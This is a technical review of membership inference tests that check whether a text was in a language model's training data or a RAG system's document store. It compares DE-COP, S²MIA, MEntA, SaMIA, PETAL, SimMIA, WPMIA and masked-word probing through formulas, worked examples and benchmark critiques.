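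The 0.9 is also hard to interpret because the newer of the study's two benchmarks splits Wikipedia articles about events by date, counting those from before March 2024 as members and later ones as non-members. A model tuned on such labels could learn to recognise recent news instead of its own training data. Hayes and colleagues discount earlier results for the same flaw. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) adds that groups split by date can also differ in topic and style.

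Another approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows a model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asks which is the original. A tendency to answer yes no longer matters, because all four passages are presented equally as possible originals. Models also favour certain positions in a list, so the test presents each set of four passages in all 24 possible orders. The book's score is the average over many passages, and books published after the model's training show what score to expect for a book that was not in the training data.

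On models that return only text, DE-COP identified suspect books with an average accuracy of 72%. People did poorly at the same task with both old and new books, which Duarte and colleagues take as a sign that the models had trained on the books they recognised. But the models may have recognised some books from quotations. The model picked the original in nearly 80% of the passages from *The Hobbit*, which readers quote widely online, and it could have learned some of those sentences without training on the book itself. Comparing old and new books also has the weakness of any split by date.

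More recently, *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) tests whether a model's training data contained information about a particular person or organisation, without asking the model about membership. Zhu and Yang give the model a name and up to 25 related names as clues, and ask "Who is" or "What is" the target. They repeat this with the clues reordered, removed or replaced, and measure how similar the answers are, on the theory that a model with real information about the target will keep giving the same facts. For people, the best version had an AUC of 0.97 on OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model whose training data is known.

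That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The members were real people, each with clues from a single Wikipedia page. Zhu and Yang made the non-members by joining halves of two real names and took each clue from a different page. Clues about one person could produce more consistent answers than a random collection, even if the model's training data never mentioned that person.

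## Scoring an answer against the target document

A tester who doubts a system's yes-or-no answer can compare its other answers with the target document. If the hospital's assistant has the velartine report, its answers about the trial should resemble the report. S²MIA, the test that Li and colleagues proposed in *Generating Is Believing*, scores this resemblance.

The tester splits the target document in two and sends only the first part, here the sentence about the patients and their dose. If the store holds the report, the retriever should fetch the whole chunk, and the model can then copy or paraphrase the rest. If not, the model has to write from other chunks and its training. The query, as Nguyen and colleagues reproduce it, also asks for a concise response using "the most relevant and matching text in the prompt", which encourages copying. The tester then measures how closely the output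 matches the document and how confidently the model wrote it. If the match is close and confidence is high, the tester counts the document as a member.

Each document Li and colleagues used was a question with its answer, so the tester could send the question and hold back the answer. A trial report has no obvious place to split it, and a system that receives half of one may not continue it.

### Counting shared runs of words

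The published version of S²MIA measures the match with BLEU, a score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002 to grade machine translations. BLEU counts the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that an output shares with a reference text. For each *n* from 1 to 4, let *g*ₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it.) Then

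BLEU = *B* × (*g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃ × *g*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if the output has only *c* words to the reference's *r*.

Suppose the tester holds back the sentence "For several days they could smell everything except coffee" and compares three possible outputs with it.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
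|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They could smell everything except coffee for several days. | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.75 |
| Coffee was the only thing they could not smell for several days. | 7/12 | 3/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0 |
| For several days they could not sleep. | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.46 |

The second output is correct, but it gets zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. (Many programs replace the zero with a small number, so the score is low instead.) The third output is wrong about the side effect but still gets 0.46, even after a length penalty of 0.75, because it shares the phrase "for several days they could" with the reference. That phrase is ordinary English, and a system without the report might well produce it.

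The length penalty is severe when the reference is a long document. Against a 300-word reference, a 50-word output has a *B* of 0.007 and a 60-word output has a *B* of 0.018. Ten extra words nearly triple the score, so differences in length can easily outweigh differences in content.

In *Seeing Is Believing*, an earlier version of the same paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity instead. This score compares the vectors of the output and the document, as a retriever compares a question with a chunk. It can recognise a paraphrase such as the second output, but it can also give a fairly high score to any paragraph about a migraine trial. The comparison covers the whole document, including the part the tester sent, so merely repeating the query raises the score whether or not the store holds the document.

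### Adding the model's confidence

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the similarity score varies from one run to the next. S²MIA therefore also uses the perplexity of the output. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, defines perplexity as the inverse of the probability that a model gives a text, adjusted for length. For a text *w* of *N* tokens,

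PPL(*w*) = *p*(*w*₁ … *w*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Perplexity equals exp(−LL), where LL is the average log-likelihood that loss-based tests use. The chapter illustrates it with a language of three colour words. If the model gives each word a probability of one third, every text has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely choices for each word. If the model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89. A model copying a sentence from a retrieved chunk usually gives the next word a high probability, so its perplexity should be close to 1.

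Perplexity depends on the text, the model used to compute it and, here, the prompt with its hidden chunks. *Seeing Is Believing* treats it as something a tester can compute from the output text alone, and presents S²MIA as a black-box test. A tester could compute the answer's perplexity with an open model, but that would measure how ordinary the wording is, not how confident the hospital's model was given the chunks. Measuring that confidence requires token probabilities from the system.

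The tester now has two numbers for each document, similarity and perplexity. One version of S²MIA tries every pair of cutoffs on documents of known membership and keeps the pair that works best. It labels a new document as a member if the similarity is at or above its cutoff and the perplexity is at or below its own. A second version trains a classifier on the two numbers, so the boundary between members and non-members can have any shape.

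### How much survives without token probabilities

Li and colleagues tested S²MIA with 100 members and 100 non-members on a RAG system that used Llama 2 7B and stored HealthCareMagic conversations. With both numbers, the AUC was 0.801 using thresholds and 0.820 using a trained classifier. With similarity alone, which is all that a black-box tester can measure, the AUC rose to 0.927 using thresholds but fell to 0.665 using the classifier.

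These results are hard to interpret because the figures are inconsistent. For the threshold version with similarity alone, the paper reports a precision of 88.5% and a TPR of 30.2%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, those figures imply that about 63% of the verdicts were right, but the paper reports 70.9%. The paper's best combination reached an AUC of at least 0.964, but it also used the model's loss, entropy and confidence, none of which an outsider can see.

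Other researchers have run S²MIA as a baseline, usually with worse results than its original paper reported. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini. Without perplexity, the AUC was 0.46 on HealthCareMagic, 0.64 on a collection of Bing questions and 0.67 on a simplified version of Natural Questions. Adding perplexity raised these to 0.57, 0.69 and 0.68. The low scores on HealthCareMagic were partly due to retrieval. Given only half of a conversation, the retriever fetched 62% of the members, compared with 93% when the tester pasted in the full text to ask about it directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that many conversations between patients and doctors are too alike.

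The same run shows that precision and TPR can be misleading. Similarity alone had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, yet its precision was 79% and its TPR 96%. A test can get figures like these by calling almost everything a member when about four-fifths of the sample are members. Liu and colleagues warn that this may explain such results in their baselines.

Naseh and colleagues ran the text-only version with BLEU on scientific and medical papers, using four models and three collections. The AUC ranged from 0.680 to 0.825, and at an FPR of 1% the test found between 2% and 28% of the members. The search fetched at least 94.5% of the members in every collection, so the weakness lay in the answers or the score. BLEU's length penalty may have contributed, because Naseh and colleagues compared each answer with the whole document.

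### A threshold can learn the subject

S²MIA's cutoffs depend on a reference set, and the easiest non-members to find for it are texts of a different kind from those in the store. For example, an outsider can be fairly confident that a hospital's store contains no film reviews, but cannot list the migraine trials it lacks.

If the reference non-members are film reviews, the cutoff may separate medical text from film reviews rather than members from non-members. A medical assistant whose store holds many medical papers will write something close to almost any trial report, so a report it does not hold could score far above the film reviews and pass as a member. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Seeing Is Believing* by drawing members and non-members from the same dataset, so their AUCs do not show how well the test works when the reference non-members are other kinds of text.

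Research on training data has shown how large this effect can be. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine adding "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every training text and to no others. A test could then identify the members almost perfectly without querying the model. They also cite a real benchmark whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. A simple word-counting classifier with no access to the model found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than any membership test proposed on that benchmark.

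A tester can also use a classifier that sees only the texts to check the reference set. If the classifier can tell members from non-members, the set is unsuitable. Wang and colleagues ran this check on their own benchmark, which takes members from before a chosen point in a shuffled stream of training data and non-members from after it. Their classifiers, which used four ways of representing the text, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. For a document store, the check needs no queries to the system.

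### Similar is not the same as supported

Even with a well-matched reference set, an answer can resemble the target document simply because both are about the same subject, such as migraine. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similarity score as the sum of a part that comes from the document and a part that comes from the shared subject. They do not measure the two parts separately, but the second is clearly present for non-members too. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to S²MIA, and Guan and colleagues add that any threshold is unstable because the scores of members and non-members overlap.

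Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it gives the same score whichever text comes first. It therefore cannot detect whether the document supports the output, because support runs in one direction. "Patients took velartine every day" follows from the trial report, but the report does not follow from that sentence. BLEU cannot detect support either, although it is not strictly symmetric. It gives a score of 0.66 to "For several days they could smell nothing except coffee", which reverses the finding.

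A correct answer can also get a low similarity score. Nguyen and colleagues put the similarity below 0.4 for a document that says patients received 500 mg twice daily and an output that says the dose was 1 g per day. The output is right, but the two phrasings have little in common.

Nguyen and colleagues propose entailment as an alternative to cosine similarity. A text entails a claim if the claim follows from it. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate the probabilities that a text entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two measures on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that evidence either supports or contradicts. Cosine similarity gave the supported and contradicted claims heavily overlapping scores, while the probability of entailment separated them clearly. NLI models are trained to make this distinction, so the comparison shows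 that they can recognise support, but not yet that support reveals membership.

### MEntA's five open questions

In MEntA, Nguyen and colleagues' test, the tester asks five open questions instead of sending half the document. A language model writes the questions from specific details in the beginning, middle and end of the target. The tester puts a short summary of the document before each question to help the retriever find the document, an idea taken from Naseh and colleagues. For the velartine report, a question might be "What unusual side effect did patients report, and how long did it last?"

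The tester splits each answer into single sentences, treats each sentence as a claim, and asks an NLI model whether the report entails it. An answer counts as a hit if entailment is the most probable of the three verdicts for at least one claim. The tester also checks whether any sentence amounts to "I don't know", by comparing it with seven standard ways of declining to answer. With *n* questions, the score is

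score = (1/*n*) × [(*E*₁ − *U*₁) + … + (*E*ₙ − *U*ₙ)]

where *E* is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and *U* is 1 if the system said it did not know and 0 otherwise. Three hits, one "I don't know" and one answer that is neither give a score of 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1, and with five questions it can take eleven values.

The argument for counting hits applies when every answer is either right or wrong. If "I don't know" is a third possible outcome, the best weight for each outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for members to its probability for non-members. Giving every hit +1 and every "I don't know" −1 is a convenient approximation of these weights.

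Requiring the target document to entail only one claim per answer is a lenient standard. If the system replies that most patients on a migraine drug had fewer attacks, the report entails something very similar, but anyone could have guessed that. Nguyen and colleagues tried requiring several entailed sentences per answer with one of their models, Phi-4, and the AUC hardly changed.

### Entailment against similarity

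Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their case with a paper on flame retardants (PBDEs) and the age at which girls start menstruating. One claim in a system's answer was that the excerpts lacked enough detail about which of the chemicals behave like oestrogen. That sentence had a cosine similarity to the paper of 0.72, just above their cutoff of 0.7, but the probability that the paper entailed it was only 0.24.

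The sentence shares the paper's subject but reports nothing from it, so the example does show that similarity is too loose a measure. It is an odd example for a membership test, though, because the store did contain the paper. Scoring by similarity would have counted the sentence as evidence of membership and been correct by accident, while scoring by entailment would have counted it as a miss.

The direct comparison is more persuasive because Nguyen and colleagues kept the questions, the retrieval and the number of queries the same, and only replaced the entailment check with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, entailment gave the higher AUC with all four models. The comparison is slightly unfair to similarity, since a fixed cutoff treats scores of 0.71 and 0.95 the same. Averaging the similarities or tuning the cutoff for each model might have narrowed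 the gap.

### What MEntA achieved

The main experiment used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of three collections. The systems retrieved three documents per question. The table gives the AUC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Model | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.989 / 78% | 0.991 / 91% | 0.893 / 71% |
| Command R 7B | 0.973 / 42% | 0.984 / 88% | 0.860 / 50% |
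| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.935 / 36% | 0.936 / 62% | 0.801 / 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.836 / 34% | 0.799 / 31% | 0.757 / 33% |

The AUC ranges from 0.757 to 0.991 and depends heavily on which model writes the answers. It was lowest with Gemma, the smallest model, on every collection. A small model may fail to use a document even when the retriever supplies it. For all four models, the AUC was lowest on TREC-COVID, perhaps because its papers are all about one disease. If the store lacks one paper, another may well support the same claims, and Nguyen and colleagues say that false positives can occur when a non-member closely resembles a stored document.

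Even with the best result in the table, slightly fewer than half of the positives would be correct if one candidate in 100 were a member.

The TPR at 1% FPR is also less stable than the AUC. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a different retriever for Llama on TREC-COVID, the AUC fell only from 0.801 to 0.796, but the TPR rose from 31% to 50%. With so few possible scores, a small change in how many non-members get a high score can move the threshold for 1% FPR a lot.

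The questions have to be specific to the document. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with broad questions on the same topics, which a system could plausibly answer without the target document, the AUC with Llama fell by 0.109 to 0.214.

They also wanted to rule out the summary as the source of the signal. The summary tells the system something about the document, so an answer that merely repeats it will contain a claim that the document entails. To test this, they switched retrieval off and asked the original questions again. The AUC dropped to between 0.483 and 0.524, and they concluded that the signal comes from the retrieved text. But without retrieval, a system treats members and non-members identically, so the AUC would be near 0.5 however many hits the summary produced. Comparing the hit rate for non-members, p0, with and without the summary would settle the matter.

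The tested systems may also have made members easier to tell from non-members. They were instructed to answer only from the retrieved context and to reply "I don't know" when it was insufficient. With Phi-4, most non-members had negative scores, which is possible only if the system often replied that it did not know. Much of the separation may therefore come from the penalty for those replies rather than from entailment, but no published comparison removes the penalty to test this. An assistant that fills gaps from its training would decline less often, and some of the claims it made instead would be true of the missing document.

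## Scoring continuations to detect training data

Suppose the hospital's assistant had no document store, and a tester wanted to know whether its language model had been trained on the velartine report. The only trace of training would be a slight increase in the probability the model assigns to the report's wording. A tester who sees only the model's output text would have to estimate that probability from samples.

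If a model writes a sentence with probability 0.2, about a fifth of a large set of samples will be that sentence. Counting exact matches doesn't work for longer passages, because even a model that gave every word of a 30-word passage a probability of 0.5 would write the whole passage only about once in a billion tries. Tests that use only the output text therefore give credit for partial matches.

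### Averaging whole continuations

Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a test called SaMIA. The tester cuts the target text in half, sends the first half (the prefix) and samples ten continuations. ROUGE-1 measures the share of words in the true second half (the suffix) that appear anywhere in a continuation. For continuations *c*₁ to *c*ₘ and suffix *y*, the score is the average:

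score = (1/*m*) × [ROUGE-1(*c*₁, *y*) + … + ROUGE-1(*c*ₘ, *y*)]

A variant multiplies each term by the size of the continuation after zlib compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a model that keeps repeating one sentence scores lower.

The test set was WikiMIA, which uses older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members. A word-counting classifier beat the membership tests on this benchmark. The table compares SaMIA's AUC with that of two gray-box tests, plain loss and Min-K%, the second of which uses only the least probable tokens.

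| Model | SaMIA | SaMIA with zlib | Loss | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

SaMIA performs roughly as well as tests that use the model's probabilities, but its scores on long texts raise its averages considerably. The averages weight four text lengths equally, although there were 776 texts of 32 words and only 82 of 256 words. On OPT, SaMIA's AUC was 0.55 for the shortest texts and 0.80 for the longest.

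ROUGE-1 also doesn't penalize length, so a model that writes more will cover more of the suffix by chance. The models could write up to 1,024 tokens, while the longest suffix had 128 words. When Kaneko and colleagues divided the matches by the length of the continuation instead of the suffix, the AUC fell to 0.51 on OPT and 0.54 on Llama 2. They suggest it fell because a model rarely reproduces a text without adding something. It may instead have fallen because part of SaMIA's signal came from how much the models wrote.

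### Predicting one token at a time

A long continuation can drift away from the target even when the model has memorised it. If the model picks the right word 60% of the time, it has a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row, and after the first mistake it is continuing its own text. He, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that only the first token of each reply carries a useful signal. Their test, PETAL, sends the model the target's first token, then its first two, then its first three, and so on, and records only the next token each time.

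PETAL then compares each generated token with the true one, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. A model that writes "tea" where the report has "coffee" gets more credit than one that writes "thunder". To turn similarities into probabilities, the tester uses a second model whose probabilities are visible, GPT-2 XL. For each target text, the tester runs the same queries on GPT-2 XL and fits a straight line:

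log *p* ≈ β × similarity + α

The tester applies this line to the similarities from the model under test and averages the results to estimate the model's log-likelihood on the text.

PETAL had an AUC of 0.64 for Pythia 6.9B on 32-word WikiMIA texts, the same as a test using the model's real perplexity. For the same model, its average AUC on seven kinds of text from the Pile, a large public training collection, was 0.67, compared with 0.70 for real perplexity. Older text-only tests, which reword the prefix and check how much the output changes, had AUCs close to 0.5 on WikiMIA.

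Part of PETAL's score depends only on GPT-2 XL, not on the model under test. A least-squares line always passes through the averages of its data, so the score equals GPT-2 XL's log-likelihood on the text plus β times the difference between the two models' average similarities. The log-likelihood term cannot reveal membership, because GPT-2 XL did not train on Wikipedia, but it can still separate members from non-members if the members are easier to predict.

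One of He and colleagues' baselines suggests that the member texts in WikiMIA were also easier for GPT-2 XL to predict than the non-members. The baseline subtracts the tested model's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's to cancel out how difficult each text is. Across four models, its AUC on WikiMIA was between 0.40 and 0.50, while the tested models' perplexity alone gave 0.58 to 0.64.

PETAL also requires the tester to know how the model splits text into tokens, so *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* classifies it as gray-box.

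### Keeping the best match

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* introduced the N-Gram Coverage Attack in August 2025. The attack scores whole continuations. The tester sends the model the first half of a text, usually with an instruction to continue it as close to verbatim as possible, and samples 50 continuations, or 100 for passages from books. Each continuation can be no longer than the original second half, so extra length cannot raise the score.

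Coverage is the share of the suffix's words that fall inside a long enough run of words shared with the continuation:

coverage = (suffix words inside a shared run of at least *n* words) / (all suffix words)

The test keeps the highest coverage among the samples instead of the average.

Suppose the prefix is the whole velartine report except its last sentence, and the suffix is that nine-word sentence, "For several days they could smell everything except coffee". The table gives scores for three possible continuations. Coverage counts only runs of at least three words.

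| Continuation | ROUGE-1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both complained of dizziness and a dry mouth. | 0/9 | 0/9 |
| They could not taste coffee for several days. | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| For several days they could smell everything except their morning coffee. | 9/9 | 8/9 |

SaMIA would average the ROUGE-1 column and get 0.56. The N-Gram Coverage Attack would take the highest coverage, 0.89. The second continuation scores two thirds on ROUGE-1 because that metric counts common words even when they are in the wrong order. Its coverage is only one third, which comes from the phrase "for several days".

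The choice between average and maximum matters more with many samples. If one continuation in 50 was like the third and the other 49 were like the first, the average coverage would be 0.02, but the maximum would still be 0.89. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) likewise argues that memorisation may show up as a few nearly exact continuations, which an average hides. On Pythia 2.8B and texts from the Pile, pooling the 5-grams that any sample got right gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for SaMIA's average. With the maximum, however, every extra sample gives a non-member another chance to match by luck.

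On WikiMIA, coverage gave AUCs of 0.60 to 0.65 on four sizes of the first LLaMA model, slightly below Min-K% at 0.64 to 0.70. On passages from well-known and recent books, it reached 0.84 to 0.91 on three versions of GPT-3.5, which do not provide the probabilities that gray-box tests need. On the Pile, where members and non-members come from the same sources, coverage reached only 0.53 to 0.54 on Pythia models, and the loss was hardly better at 0.54 to 0.56.

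### Adding other texts before the target

SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (January 2026), combines PETAL's short replies with repeated sampling. It works with ordinary words, so the tester doesn't need to know the model's tokens. For each word of the target after the first, the tester sends all the words before it and samples the next word 100 times. The word's score *s* is the average similarity between the samples and the true word, on a scale from 0 to 1.

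The tester then does it all again with several known non-members, *P*, placed before the target. The final score compares the two runs over the *L* words of the text:

score = −(1/*L*) × sum over all words of [*s*(word | *P* and preceding words) / *s*(word | preceding words)]

The idea comes from ReCaLL, a gray-box test based on the finding that a passage is harder to predict when unfamiliar text precedes it, especially if the passage is a member of the training data. Members should therefore have lower ratios and, because of the minus sign, higher scores. Scoring a 32-word text takes about 6,200 requests.

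The table gives AUCs on two benchmarks. The WikiMIA results are for 32-word texts and Pythia 6.9B. The MIMIR results are for the version of Pythia 6.9B trained on a deduplicated Pile; MIMIR draws members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split. "Exact" SimMIA counts only samples identical to the true word.

| Test | Access | WikiMIA | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gray-box | 0.64 | 0.74 |
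| ReCaLL | Gray-box | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| PETAL | Tokens visible | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SaMIA | Black-box | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SimMIA, exact | Black-box | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SimMIA | Black-box | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SimMIA is far better than SaMIA on both benchmarks. On WikiMIA, most of the gain depends on the added non-members. Without them, SimMIA's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

Methods that use added texts may be detecting something other than membership. WikiMIA's non-members are all articles about recent events, and a model given seven of them should predict an eighth more easily. ReCaLL's performance fits this explanation, since it gains 0.22 over the plain loss on WikiMIA, where members and non-members differ in date, and nothing on MIMIR, where they don't. SimMIA also works better when the added texts resemble the target, with an AUC of 0.78 for the most similar texts and 0.58 for the least similar.

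### Rebuilding the log-likelihood from words

Niu and colleagues object that SimMIA's score does not estimate any probability. Their test, WPMIA (September 2026), also samples the next word 100 times at each position, but it estimates the probability of the actual next word and takes the logarithm before combining the values across words.

With 100 samples, a word of probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing, and its estimated probability would then be zero. WPMIA avoids this by giving partial credit to similar words:

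estimated *p* = average over the samples of exp((cosine similarity − 1)/τ)

With τ at 0.2, an exact match scores 1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.05. SimMIA would score the last two words 0.9 and 0.7, which barely separates a near-synonym from a loosely related word.

Averaging the logarithms over the text gives an estimated log-likelihood, LL. The tester estimates it three times: for the target alone, after seven known non-members, and after seven known members. The score is

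score = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL alone

If the three values are −2.6, −2.1 and −2.0, the score is 0.25. Dividing by LL alone adjusts for how predictable the text is to begin with.

On WikiMIA, WPMIA's AUC averaged 0.82 to 0.85 over four open models, depending on text length, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for exact SimMIA. On OPT, it was higher than ReCaLL's at every length, even though ReCaLL uses the real probabilities. Again, most of this comes from the added texts. On Pythia 6.9B, the estimated log-likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, a little below the 0.60 to 0.65 of the true loss. Sampling therefore recovers most of the weak membership signal in the hidden probabilities.

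The added texts must also be labeled correctly. With two of the 14 mislabeled, the AUC on Pythia fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and with six mislabeled it fell to 0.49. Correctly labeled code from GitHub gave an AUC of only 0.57 on these Wikipedia texts. An outside auditor rarely has texts known to be in the training data, but Niu and colleagues suggest using public text that developers commonly train on, or machine-written substitutes, which gave an AUC of 0.75.

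The method also needs many queries. Niu and colleagues cut the samples to ten per word for commercial models, but 240 short texts still took about 240,000 requests per model. This cost $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $267, or just over a dollar per text, for GPT-5-Chat.

### The signal comes from memorisation

With any scoring method, a continuation can match the suffix because the model has memorised the suffix or because it was easy to guess, and only memorisation is evidence of membership. Maricato cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others, which found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt.

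How often an ordinary document is repeated in the training data may matter most for detecting it. Maricato gave Pythia 2.8B the openings of documents from the Pile and measured how much of each suffix the model's sampled continuations recovered. For code from GitHub, which contains many copies, the samples recovered on average 71% of a member's 5-grams and 27% of a non-member's. For Wikipedia articles and general web pages, members and non-members differed by about one percentage point. Across all the documents, sampling did not significantly outperform a classifier that never queried the model.

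Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore weaken the signal, but the evidence is mixed. He et al. found that PETAL's AUC barely changed on models trained on a deduplicated Pile. But those models made about one and a half passes over the smaller dataset, so they still saw some of the text more than once.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection, often involves several passes over the data and gives stronger detection results. PETAL reached an AUC of 0.87 on a LLaMA model that another developer had fine-tuned on medical conversations. The N-Gram Coverage Attack reached 0.72 to 0.85 on TÜLU, a family of LLaMA models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

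A larger model has more capacity to memorise. Maricato took 500 Pile documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave the model the text just before it and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if the model reproduced the exact address or number after this text but not after an unrelated prefix. The share of leaked documents rose from 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters to 16.6% for one with 6.9 billion. Some of these addresses may appear in other documents about the same person, so a leak does not prove that the model memorised that particular document. Model size affects the membership tests less. On WikiMIA, coverage rose only from 0.60 to 0.65 between LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters.

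Length helps detection because a longer text has more places where a trace of training can appear, and a longer prefix makes it clearer which text the model should continue. SaMIA and PETAL did better on longer texts, but results for SimMIA and WPMIA hardly changed between 32 and 128 words, perhaps because the added texts supplied most of their signal.

An assistant can quote text from a document store without having memorised it in training. If the hospital adds a single copy of the velartine report to the store this afternoon, the assistant can quote it tonight, because the retrieved text appears in its prompt. Even a small model can copy a sentence from its prompt that it could never have memorised from one pass in training.

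### Do newer models resist these tests?

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* concludes that newer models such as GPT-4o are more resistant to membership inference. It bases this on results from WikiMIA-2024 Hard, a benchmark that pairs the 2016 version of a Wikipedia summary (the member) with a version from 2024 or later (the non-member). Coverage had an AUC of 0.55 on GPT-4o and 0.58 to 0.64 on three versions of GPT-3.5.

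The paper's other recent benchmark, WikiMIA-24, shows the opposite pattern. It compares articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, and the AUC was 0.83 on GPT-4o but only 0.65 to 0.68 on GPT-3.5. A larger model may have learned more about older events, whether or not it memorised the articles.

GPT-4o's training data, rather than resistance, may also explain the low score on the harder benchmark. That data runs to late 2023, so it may well include later versions of these summaries, some of them closer to the 2024 text than to the 2016 text. It would then cover the supposed members and non-members almost equally well.

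Results on models from 2025 show no general resistance either. WikiMIA-25 compares events that Wikipedia added in 2015 and 2016 with events from March to September 2025. The table gives AUCs for 32-word texts with ten samples per word. The SimMIA figures are for the version with partial credit. The figures from the SimMIA paper come first, followed by those Niu and colleagues measured when they reran it.

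| Model | SimMIA, original | SimMIA, repeated | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The two sets of SimMIA results agree on Gemini but not on Claude, where the same test on the same benchmark performed fairly well in the original experiment and poorly in the repeat. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 51% of Claude's supposed members the first time and 6% the second. With ten samples per word and about 120 texts in each group, the results can vary a lot by chance, and they also depend on which texts are added.

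These benchmarks also assume that the models trained on the old Wikipedia articles. That is likely, but the companies do not publish their training data, so an outsider cannot check the labels.

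## Masked words and questions only the document answers

Much of any text is ordinary wording that a system could produce by chance, so content probing tests only details that are hard to guess.

Liu and colleagues' test, MBA, removes a few words from the target document, sends the rest to the system and asks it to fill the gaps. The masked copy is still very similar to the original, which helps the search find the original. The score is the share of blanks the system fills correctly.

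### Choosing the words to mask

The tester cuts the document into segments of equal length, one for each blank, and masks the word that is hardest to predict in each. To find that word, the tester runs the text through a separate proxy language model (GPT-2 XL in the experiments). At each position, the proxy ranks all possible next words by probability, given the text so far. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a doctor advises a patient to visit a dentist, and the proxy ranks "doctor" first, "medical" second and "dentist" third. The tester masks the word with the largest rank number in each segment. MBA never masks punctuation or very common words such as "the".

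Choosing what to mask by rank alone produces some bad blanks, because language models split rare words into pieces. For example, "canestan", a medicine, becomes "can", "est" and "an". If only "est" is masked, a system may fail to fill the gap even with the document in its prompt. MBA therefore treats the pieces as one word and gives it the rank of the piece that is hardest to predict.

Spelling mistakes also get large ranks. If a patient typed "nearlt", a system that has the original text will often correct it to "nearly". MBA uses a spelling model to find such words and accepts either spelling.

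MBA never masks two words in a row, because if the tester masked both words of "walking unsteadily", a system may put the whole phrase in the first blank and whatever comes next in the second.

The table shows the AUC for several ways of choosing blanks, on the three collections that Liu and colleagues also used to test S²MIA.

| How the tester chooses blanks | HealthCareMagic | Bing questions | Natural Questions |
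|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| By rank only | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| By rank, keeping split words whole | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full MBA, with spelling correction | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| By asking a language model to choose | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Keeping words whole improved the results more than ranking did. On Natural Questions, ranking alone did worse than choosing at random, probably because it favours word fragments that no system can restore neatly.

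### What three blanks would reveal

Suppose the tester masks three words of the velartine report:

> (Blank A) patients with chronic migraine took 40 mg of velartine once a (blank B) for twelve weeks. Most had fewer attacks. Two patients reported an unusual side effect. For several days they could smell everything except (blank C).

The next table uses invented hit rates to illustrate how much the blanks can differ. The last column gives the factor by which a correct answer multiplies the odds of membership.

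| Blank | Missing word | p1 | p0 | Effect of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thirty-seven | 0.90 | 0.02 | × 45 |
| B | day | 0.98 | 0.95 | × 1.03 |
| C | coffee | 0.90 | 0.15 | × 6 |

Blank A is the most informative, because the number of patients can't be inferred from the rest of the report. Blank B is almost useless, because people take most medicines "once a day". Blank C is in between, because coffee is unusual in a trial report, but a model that has to name something with a smell may well guess it.

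The proxy is given only the text before each word, whereas the system under test is given the whole masked document. MBA masks only one occurrence of a word, so a later sentence such as "All thirty-seven patients finished the trial" would leave the answer to blank A in the query.

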